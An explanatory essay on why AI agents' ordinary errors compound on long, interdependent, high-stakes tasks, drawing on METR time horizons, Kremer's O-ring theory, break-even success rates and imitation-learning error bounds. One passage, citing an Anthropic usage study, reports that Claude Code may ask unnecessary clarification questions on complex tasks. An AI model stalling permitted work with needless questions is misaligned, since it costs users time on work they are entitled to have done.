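# Why AI errors accumulate on hard, long and high-stakes tasks

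## What counts as a consequential, difficult or long task

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running programs, and sees the results as it goes. Its mistakes can add up over a long series, so an agent that rarely errs at any one step still often fails the whole task. This matters most in work where failure has serious consequences, such as research, finance or running computer systems. An agent can ruin a project there through a series of ordinary mistakes, even while pursuing exactly the goal its user set.

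Whether to expect more of these failures in important work than in routine work depends on how importance, difficulty and length are correlated. Everyday speech blurs the three (a "big job" may be important, difficult or long), so each needs its own definition here.

### Agents, steps and scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an agent in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. The later ones were written with planning software and language models in mind. In present-day agents, a language model selects the actions, and a program around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes it information, carries out the actions and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic,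 which makes the Claude models, therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

A step is one action or decision within a task that can be right or wrong. Opening a particular file is a step, and so is deciding that a failed test does not matter. Steps have no natural size. In AXRP's 2025 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein estimated that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. But they did a good deal of reasoning before each action, and some scaffolds had the model propose several actions, review them and pick one. A single action can therefore contain many decisions, so an error rate per step means little unless we know how much work counts as one step.

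Tests usually score a task as a whole. Anthropic calls one attempt a trial, the full record of it the transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it made a booking, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A grader (a program, another AI model or a person) then compares the transcript or the outcome with set criteria. Some tests require every check to pass, and others add up scores and apply a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

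METR scores each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this for tasks with a continuous score by setting a pass mark that represented human performance. For one set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task, because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time.

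With a pass mark of this kind, a single error can fail the whole task. An agent that gets nine-tenths of a job right receives a zero, just like an agent that gets nowhere. An agent can also receive a zero without making a mistake. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. In another case, the instructions asked for a script without saying where to put it, but the grader looked in only one place.

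### Stakes and difficulty

Stakes are the loss that follows if nobody catches and undoes an error in the task. They depend on the setting at least as much as on the work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They also contrast a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The underlying model could be the same in each pair, but the settings differ in whether a human has to act on the output before it has an effect, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. On this definition, having a second person read a contract lowers the chance of a loss but not the stakes, which are the size of that loss.

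Approving one large payment is a short task with high stakes. It takes a few minutes and perhaps one real decision, but money sent to a fraudster may never come back. A task from METR's collection, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is long but has low stakes. It involves writing software that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without counting any of them twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, but a bug in a test environment loses no one any money. In a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks are punishing.

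Difficulty is how likely a given agent is to fail a task or step under stated conditions, which include the tools, the instructions and the budget of time or computation. It depends on the agent because different tasks are hard for people and AI systems. Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI systems fail at some simple problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that humans solve in moments, but quickly complete other tasks that would take a human an extremely long time.

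One can put this in mathematical form. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They assigned each task a hidden difficulty θ, which they inferred from the pattern of successes and failures, and modelled the chance p that a system succeeds in a single run as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the system's ability and β is a positive constant common to all systems. Failure becomes likelier as θ outruns α, so the same task can be hard for one agent and easy for another. A single number per task is still a simplification, because it ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, and Nguyen and Fithian allow for some variation that ability and difficulty together do not capture.

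An average failure rate of 50% across many tasks can describe an agent that makes mistakes at random, or one that reliably lacks some skill that half the tasks require. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

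An open mathematical problem is about as difficult as a task gets, but a wrong attempt does no immediate harm beyond wasting computing time and perhaps a reader's time. The error becomes consequential when somebody relies on the false result, for instance by designing a cipher around it.

### Length and interdependence

Task length can mean the number of steps a task needs or the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR uses human time. Its tasks range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, to a nine-minute repair of the input files for a molecular simulation, to an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. It uses these times to calculate an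 agent's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The agent typically finishes several times faster than the human, so task length in this sense does not measure how long the agent runs.

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make fixes to METR's own software. METR's figures are for a skilled person who is new to the project.

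Human completion times also leave out how rare the required skill is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which is hard to define. Time tracks the number of actions only loosely, since eight hours of work may hold hundreds of easy steps or a handful of very hard ones. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, and Rein thought it relied more on expertise than on a long chain of actions. Human time also tracks difficulty unevenly. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and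 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR also requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand unrelated one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few details doesn't count as one long task either, since many people, or many copies of a model, could search in parallel.

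METR's counterexample is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. No one can divide this work among people in advance. It differs from the thousand problems in its interdependence, the degree to which later steps rely on the results of earlier ones. Interdependence also extends beyond a single task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and to other people, while most AI benchmarks use self-contained ones.

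Interdependence is easy to confuse with a strict pass mark. If a client pays only for a complete set of a thousand correct answers, one wrong answer makes the whole set fail, even though no problem depends on any other. Errors accumulate here because every answer must be right. In the debugging case, a wrong diagnosis in the first hour can also send the next five hours in the wrong direction.

### The argument in four premises

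The case for expecting ordinary failures to cluster in important work runs as follows.

1. Consequential tasks, meaning those with high stakes, tend to be harder, longer and more interdependent than routine ones.
2. Errors at single steps compound over the length of a task, because the chances of error at each step combine.
3. Interdependence lets one error damage later steps.
4. Agents do not repair enough of their errors. Repair means noticing an error and undoing its effects before the task ends.

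Conclusion: ordinary errors concentrate in consequential work, with no intent needed.

None of the premises is about the agent's goals. If they hold, we should expect repeated failures on important projects even from an agent that does not want to fail, although any given failure could still be deliberate.

"Harder" in premise 1 must refer to the individual steps of a task, meaning that a typical decision in consequential work goes wrong more often than a typical decision in routine work. Length and interdependence then make failure of the whole task more likely still. If "harder" instead meant a higher chance of failing the whole task, premise 1 would already contain the conclusion, and the other premises would be unnecessary. Premise 1 is also the only premise that connects failure to stakes. Without it, the other three still predict that long, interdependent tasks fail more often, but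 those tasks might be no more important than the rest.

Premise 1 would be false if the most damaging errors mostly happened in short, simple tasks such as payment approvals, or if the important work people hand to agents were no harder or longer than the routine work. Because the premise claims a tendency, a single counterexample would not refute it, but a broad lack of correlation between stakes and difficulty or length would. METR (2026) reports one finding that points this way. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real payouts, and METR could not explain why. Price is only a rough stand-in for stakes, but a similar result across many fields would seriously weaken the argument.

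The argument that errors compound assumes that a task needs most of its steps to go right. Premise 2 is weaker when many routes lead to an acceptable result, because a mistake may then only delay the agent. It would also be wrong if agents failed long tasks because of one decisive step that they cannot do at all, while the other steps went smoothly. Adding easy steps would then hardly change the odds of success. The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time are consistent with this possibility.

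Anthropic warns in its guide that agents' mistakes can "propagate and compound", which are different processes. Premise 3 concerns propagation. It would be false if later steps made little use of earlier results, or if they exposed a wrong result before it did any damage, as a failing test often does in programming. Errors may also spread in a second way. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's earlier errors raised its error rate at later steps, an effect known as self-conditioning. The effect appeared in models that answered without extended reasoning, while Qwen3 stayed relatively stable when it reasoned first. Premise 3 can be true without self-conditioning, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet makes the total wrong even if the model adds everything up correctly.

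The argument then depends on the word "enough" in premise 4. An agent could make thousands of errors and still deliver sound work if it caught and undid nearly all of them, and the premise would be false if repair kept pace as tasks grew longer and their parts more interdependent. The relevant figure is the number of errors that remain when the task ends, including any introduced during repair. Counting only corrected errors would miss these new ones, since a model that reconsiders its answers can also spoil correct ones, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out.

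## Why important work tends to be harder and to tolerate less error

Premise 1 is that high-stakes tasks tend to be harder, longer and more interdependent than routine ones. Four main reasons support different parts of this premise.

Work that makes bigger changes usually takes more steps. Correcting a phone number on a hospital's website takes one edit. Moving the hospital to a new patient records system means converting the old records, connecting the laboratories and the pharmacy, retraining the staff, and keeping the old system running until the new one works. Many of these steps may be no harder than the edit, but the whole job is far longer.

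Individual steps in important work also tend to be harder because organisations have usually standardised or automated the easy ones already. For example, a bank's software settles ordinary payments and staff handle the ones it rejects, so an agent that takes over from the staff gets the rejected payments. Organisations may not have automated less important work, so it can still have many easy steps.

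Freelance markets offer weak evidence that AI displaces easy work first. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that managers of Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, told investors that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level listings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, against 19.1% for the market as a whole. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both patterns are consistent with simple jobs disappearing while demanding ones remain, but budgets and experience levels are poor measures of how hard each step is.

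Important systems also have many dependents, so a change to one must satisfy more constraints, and far fewer versions of the change are acceptable. A programmer can freely rename a function in a private script, but the same change in a library that thousands of other programs use will break every program that still calls the function by its old name.

Finally, rare cases leave less to learn from. A finance department runs payroll every month but may go through a merger once in a decade, so its staff get little practice at mergers, and a model that learns from written examples has fewer of them. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, a study of which occupations AI might replace, Gao and Huang (2026) argue that language models fail unpredictably in such unusual cases. But people can overestimate how unusual their case is. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About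 Success and Failure* (2026), the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier says the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is a team's belief that its project is unique. Teams that believe this stop consulting the record of comparable projects, which adds to the difficulty of their work.

### The O-ring theory

An economic model from the 1990s ties the value of a product to the number of things that can go wrong in making it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger. It had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer treats production as a series of n tasks, in which a mistake at any one can sharply reduce the value of the whole product. (His "tasks" are parts of a single process, so they correspond to steps.) Leaving out capital, expected output is

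E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is the value of output per task if everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time, or one who always takes 5% off its value. The model assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

Because the qs multiply, good work at one task cannot make up for bad work at another. In Kremer's example, if q halves in both machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, however well everyone else does. A firm also cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

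Up to this point the model implies only that longer processes are more fragile. The connection with value comes from asking why anyone would use a long process at all. Kremer lets firms choose n. A manufacturer can build a basic $150 video player or an $800 machine with a timer and a remote control, which has more parts that can go wrong. Splitting one job between two people does not raise n, because it creates no new way to fail. The firm accepts a larger n only if perfect work would then be worth more per task, so B has to rise with n. In equilibrium all the workers in a firm have the same q, and the best length satisfies

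−log q = B′(n) / B(n)

The left side is the proportion of expected value lost to mistakes by adding one more task, which is close to the error rate 1 − q when errors are rare. The right side is the proportion by which one more task increases B. A firm lengthens the process until the two sides are equal.

Suppose B grows with the square root of n. The best length is then about 10 tasks if workers err 5% of the time, 50 if they err 1% of the time, and 500 if they err 0.1% of the time. The most careful workers therefore run the longest processes and make the most valuable products. The chance that every task goes right is about 60% in all three cases, because the extra care exactly offsets the extra length.

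The O-ring theory supports only part of premise 1. It gives a reason for valuable work to be long, but it does not imply that valuable work fails more often if better workers do it. A company that uses one AI model for everything, from sorting email to restructuring a database, no longer matches better workers with more valuable work. With an error rate of 1% per task, that model would complete a 10-task process without a mistake 90% of the time, and a 500-task process less than 1% of the time. The company could restore some of the matching by keeping its strongest model for its most important work.

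Kremer's evidence is indirect. For example, he notes that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft and poor countries in simpler ones such as textiles, but he grants that each such pattern could have other causes. Not all work has this structure, either. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later model of economic development, states that a problem at one point in a chain cuts output substantially if the inputs are complementary, meaning that each is worth little without the others. The economist Garett Jones, whose work Collins describes in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, added a "foolproof" sector alongside the O-ring one. If a firm asks for 20 slogans and uses only the best, for example, the 19 bad ones do no harm.

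The theory is also about value, which is not quite the same as stakes. The worst outcome in Kremer's model is a worthless product, but some failures also do harm, as when a dam fails and floods the valley below it.

### Evidence from prices, ratings and projects

A direct test of premise 1 would give the same agents many tasks with known stakes and compare how often they fail at different stakes, separately for short and long tasks. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence uses prices instead of stakes, judgements instead of failures, or people instead of AI agents.

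Prices give the premise little support. The SWE-Lancer result, which showed no link between price and success, dates from 2025, and the models of that time are long out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of work, with 240 freelance projects ranging from architecture to game development. The original professionals reported the price and working hours for each project. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version in place of the professional's. For all six agents, the share of the money earned was smaller than the share of projects completed. Manus, the best of them, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

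This is very weak evidence that expensive projects are harder, because Manus succeeded on only six projects. The average price in the collection was $633 and the median was $200, so a few expensive projects accounted for much of the total value. An agent that succeeded on six projects at random would usually have missed them. Manus's successes were worth $287 on average, above the median for the collection.

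Price also depends on how long the work takes and how scarce the skill is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the Remote Labor Index with a set of two-hour tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. Projects in the index took people 29 hours on average and cost clients about $600. Two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than that.

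O*NET, a database of American occupations, has a rating that comes closer to the definition of stakes. Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was not easy to correct, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a page that republishes the data. The 894 rated occupations average 3.03 out of 5. But each rating covers a whole occupation, so a surgeon's operations and paperwork receive the same number.

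Gao and Huang divided the work more finely. They had four language models score 2,087 work activities from O*NET, such as examining a crime scene for evidence, on how feasible each is for AI, from 0 to 3, and how much harm would follow if the AI failed, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). When 31 human experts scored a sample of 100 activities, they ranked feasibility much as the models did (a correlation of 0.88). They agreed with the models much less about harm, where the correlation was 0.57 for the technology experts and 0.53 for the experts in risk and management.

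Neither scale measures actual failures. The index that Gao and Huang build from the two scores cannot be used to test premise 1 either. It caps an activity's automation score at 0.3 when harm is 4 and sets it to zero when harm is 5, so high-stakes work is rated as hard to automate by construction.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) samples 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Claude scored each call for risk from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). Most calls were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval. Among the riskier groups of actions, deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 and retrieving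 patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real.

These scores do not measure success, so they do not show whether riskier actions go wrong more often. They do suggest that there were few opportunities for serious failures in early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic expects riskier uses to grow as agents spread to other industries.

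The study also measured the effects of complexity, which is closer to difficulty than to stakes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This may be because instructions for complex work leave more decisions open, although the model may also ask unnecessary questions. For customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If important tasks tend to be complex, they also get less supervision at each step.

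Data on large human projects show how interdependent work fails when skilled people do it, though they involve no AI agents. In *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) analysed 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran by 200% on average. These figures imply that the other five in six came in slightly under budget on average, so a minority of projects with large overruns accounts for the entire average overrun.

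*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 5,392 projects, completed between 2002 and 2014 at a total cost of $56.5 billion. The overruns followed a power law, a distribution in which most values are small but extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve. The paper proposes that the cause is interdependence between components. In its computer simulation, a problem in one component set off problems in connected components, and some of these chain reactions grew very large. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce the pattern, but not that it caused the overruns in the real projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, also by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared 23 types of project and found IT uniquely risky, mainly because of its extreme cases.

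Other kinds of large project do badly too. In Budzier's data on more than 22,000 projects from every sector, half came in on budget or better, 8% were also on time, and about 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Large projects often miss their targets, but the targets may have been too optimistic. Without a matching sample of small, unimportant projects, the data also can't show that important work fails more often than routine work.

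### Short decisions, long trivial jobs and divided work

Many high-stakes decisions are short. Approving the Challenger launch came down to a yes or a no, and the wrong answer led to the shuttle's destruction. But a good answer depended on knowing how the O-rings behaved in the cold, which takes much longer to establish. The length of such a task therefore depends on whether the agent only gives the final approval or also gathers and interprets the evidence, which adds many steps at which errors can accumulate.

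Much long work is low-stakes. The Remote Labor Index includes an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* that took a professional 30 hours and a set of earbud animations that took 60. Nobody would be harmed if these turned out badly. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, found that agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. The best agent completed 15.8% of the projects. Agents still could not transcribe music, for instance, which a professional can do quickly. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder within particular fields such as coding. Across a mix of fields, the kind of work can affect difficulty more than its length does.

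A more serious objection is that institutions split dangerous work into short, checked steps. Kremer describes a version of this in Rembrandt's workshop. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. In such processes, the most skilled workers take the last stages, where a mistake would waste the most work. An agent in a well-run hospital or bank might likewise see only small pieces of an important job, each with its own check.

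This weakens premise 1 wherever people know in advance where to divide the work. It helps less with jobs like debugging a complex system, and someone still has to make sure the finished pieces fit together. Checking the work also gets harder to keep up. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks partly because approving every action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows.

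People also choose what to delegate, and if they give agents only the safer and simpler parts of important work, those parts may be no harder than routine tasks. Most actions in Anthropic's sample were low-risk, which is consistent with such caution but may simply reflect how much of the work was programming.

Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for large projects with many connected parts, such as replacing a company's software, and least plausible for isolated decisions. There is also better evidence that important tasks are longer and more interdependent than there is that their typical step is harder. But even if important tasks were no harder than routine ones, an error rate acceptable in routine work could be far too high for them.

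### The break-even success rate

Suppose a successful task brings a gain V and a failed one a loss L. An agent that succeeds with probability p produces, on average, pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if

p > L / (V + L)

The threshold depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain. The last column of the table shows the average result for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time.

| Loss from failure | Break-even success rate | Failures at break-even | Average result at 95% success |
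|---|---|---|---|
| L = V | 50% | 1 in 2 | gain of 0.90V |
| L = 9V | 90% | 1 in 10 | gain of 0.50V |
| L = 99V | 99% | 1 in 100 | loss of 4.00V |

The agent makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but it is very useful in the first case and ruinous in the last because the tolerance for error falls. Where the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, requiring a higher success rate restricts it to shorter tasks.

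A stricter pass mark lowers p, because more of the agent's attempts count as failures, whereas higher stakes alone raise the threshold without changing p.

The formula compares delegating a task to an agent with leaving it undone, but usually the alternative is to have a person do it. The agent is then the better choice if its success rate is lower than the person's by less than the money it saves divided by V + L. If an agent saves $1,000 on a job that is worth $10,000 when it succeeds, and a failure costs $10,000, the agent can be up to 5 percentage points less reliable than the person. If a failure costs $90,000, it can be only 1 point less reliable.

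Checks make lower success rates acceptable. If a reviewer catches 90% of failures before they do damage, the break-even rate for L = 99V drops from 99% to about 91%, ignoring the reviewer's pay. This is one reason an institution can safely use an agent too unreliable to work alone.

The calculation also assumes that people weigh gains and losses equally. Gao and Huang interviewed the managers on their panel, who treated harm up to level 3 as a matter of degree but saw litigation and death as different in kind. People who think this way will demand more than the break-even rate. It is hard to tell how much more from general surveys of how accurate people want AI to be. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), one such survey, acknowledges that its "work" category groups surgeons and air-traffic controllers with people who draft internal messages.

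L is often the hardest number to estimate. It should be the average loss over all the ways a task can fail, including rare disasters. If losses are distributed like the overruns in Flyvbjerg's IT projects, a manager who has seen only ordinary failures will set L too low, and will therefore require too low a success rate from the agent.

Finding out whether an agent meets a high threshold also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%, a tester would need to see it complete about 300 representative tasks without a failure. A company that merges once a decade will never have that many mergers of its own to test on.

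## How small error rates compound over many steps

Premise 2 is that errors at single steps compound over the length of a task. In the simplest model, a task has n steps and all of them must go right. The agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, its chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and its chance of completing the task is

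P(success) = pⁿ

The reliabilities of independent components in a chain multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring model, so the chain is usually less reliable than its worst part. Engineers call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on missiles in Germany and later on rocket reliability in the United States. His colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out the special case in which n components each work with probability p, so the chain works with probability pⁿ. A rocket with 100 essential parts that each work 99% of the time works 37% of the time.

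| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The last two columns come from turning the formula round. To find the longest task that an agent completes with success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

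n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), the negative of the error rate. The task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks just as quickly. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can do 693-step tasks with a 50% success rate, but only 10-step tasks with a 99% success rate. A 99% success rate is the break-even point when a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good.

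### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic lesson from pⁿ, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism. Suppose a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. Each gain is half the size of the one before, so progress seems to be slowing on a test of single steps. But the length of task the model completes half the time doubles with each gain, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Exponential growth in task length, such as METR has measured in software work, is therefore compatible with shrinking gains per step.

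Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it means eliminating nine out of ten remaining errors, and the last ones may be the hardest to eliminate. Such gains are also hard to measure. At 99.9% accuracy, a 1,000-step test produces one error on average, so it can barely distinguish the model from one with half the error rate.

Sinha and colleagues also state that the formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. They offer the formula only as an illustration. When they had models keep a running sum, accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

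Even without such a decline, how often an agent finishes a task depends on how the risk of error is spread across steps, as well as on the average error rate. In a 100-step task with an average error rate of 1% per step, the agent finishes 37% of the time if the risk is the same at every step. If 98 of the steps always go right and the other two each fail half the time, it finishes only 25% of the time. For a given average, uneven risk within a task always lowers the chance of success.

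Uneven risk between attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the attempts carry no risk, perhaps because the instructions were unusually clear, and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average is still 1%, but the agent now finishes 57% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in attempts that were likely to fail anyway.

The chance of a flawless n-step run is pⁿ as long as each step has probability p of being correct when all earlier steps were correct. The steps don't need to be fully independent, because the chance of a flawless run is the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right after a correct step 1, and so on. What an agent does after its first mistake doesn't change how often it completes a flawless run, but it does affect how much goes wrong in total.

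### When one mistake leads to others

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, deals with this second question. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the program studies recordings of the expert and learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation. If a program learns to drive from a careful driver, the recordings nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane, with few examples of steering back from the verge. A small steering error takes the car towards the verge, where the program has had little practice and is more likely to err again.

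Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound on this effect in 2010. They assumed that the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and that the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument that errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If a learner has probability ε of making an error at each of T steps, it makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case it never recovers and forfeits the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing these losses over every t, weighted by their probabilities, gives at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the first error can happen at any of T steps and can ruin up to T steps.

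If a learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and gets every step wrong after its first error, it fails an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do produce losses that grow with the square of the task's length. Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached. The learner retrains on all the examples collected so far and repeats the cycle. A program learning to drive this way drifts towards the verge during training, and the expert shows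 it how to steer back.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. DAgger did beat earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tried it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

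Later work suggests that plain behaviour cloning is less fragile than the T²ε bound implies. That bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how well a learner does after a given number of full-length demonstrations. They studied training with logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for assigning a low probability to what the expert did, and which is also how language models learn to predict text. They bounded how far the learner's whole runs depart from the expert's, rather than bounding the error at each step and multiplying to get a total.

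Their best results assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If each step brings its own reward, the loss grows only linearly with task length. If the total reward has a fixed range, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing, the loss doesn't have to grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the tasks got longer.

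These results hold only if the learner could in principle reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. They are also weaker for experts who vary their choices, as human writers do. With such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when each step brings its own reward, unless mistakes are recoverable.

Self-conditioning can also turn one error by a language model into several. In a simple approximation from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the error rate at step t is q, the rate when all earlier steps are correct, plus a constant c times the sum of the error rates at all earlier steps. The error rate is therefore q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t.

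The paper does not estimate c, but invented values can illustrate the effect. If q is 0.1% and each error adds 3 percentage points to the risk at every later step, the average error rate across runs reaches 1.9% by step 100. The expected number of errors over the 100 steps is 0.6, compared with 0.1 if errors did not make later ones more likely. Yet 90% of runs still contain no errors, as pⁿ predicts, and the other 10% contain about six each.

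### LeCun's argument about generated text

In a March 2023 debate at New York University, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same reasoning to language models on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using all the text so far as input. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, and no wrong token is later corrected, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability approaches zero as answers get longer, however small e is. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would get fewer than 37% of 10,000-token answers entirely right.

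Models now write many pages of coherent text, so either their error rate per token is tiny or the argument's assumptions are wrong. Critics have disputed each assumption.

One objection is that few tokens are decisive. In most sentences, several words would do equally well in a given place, and grammar largely settles many of the others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split an answer into k key tokens, with a high error rate, and n − k others, with a low one:

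P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

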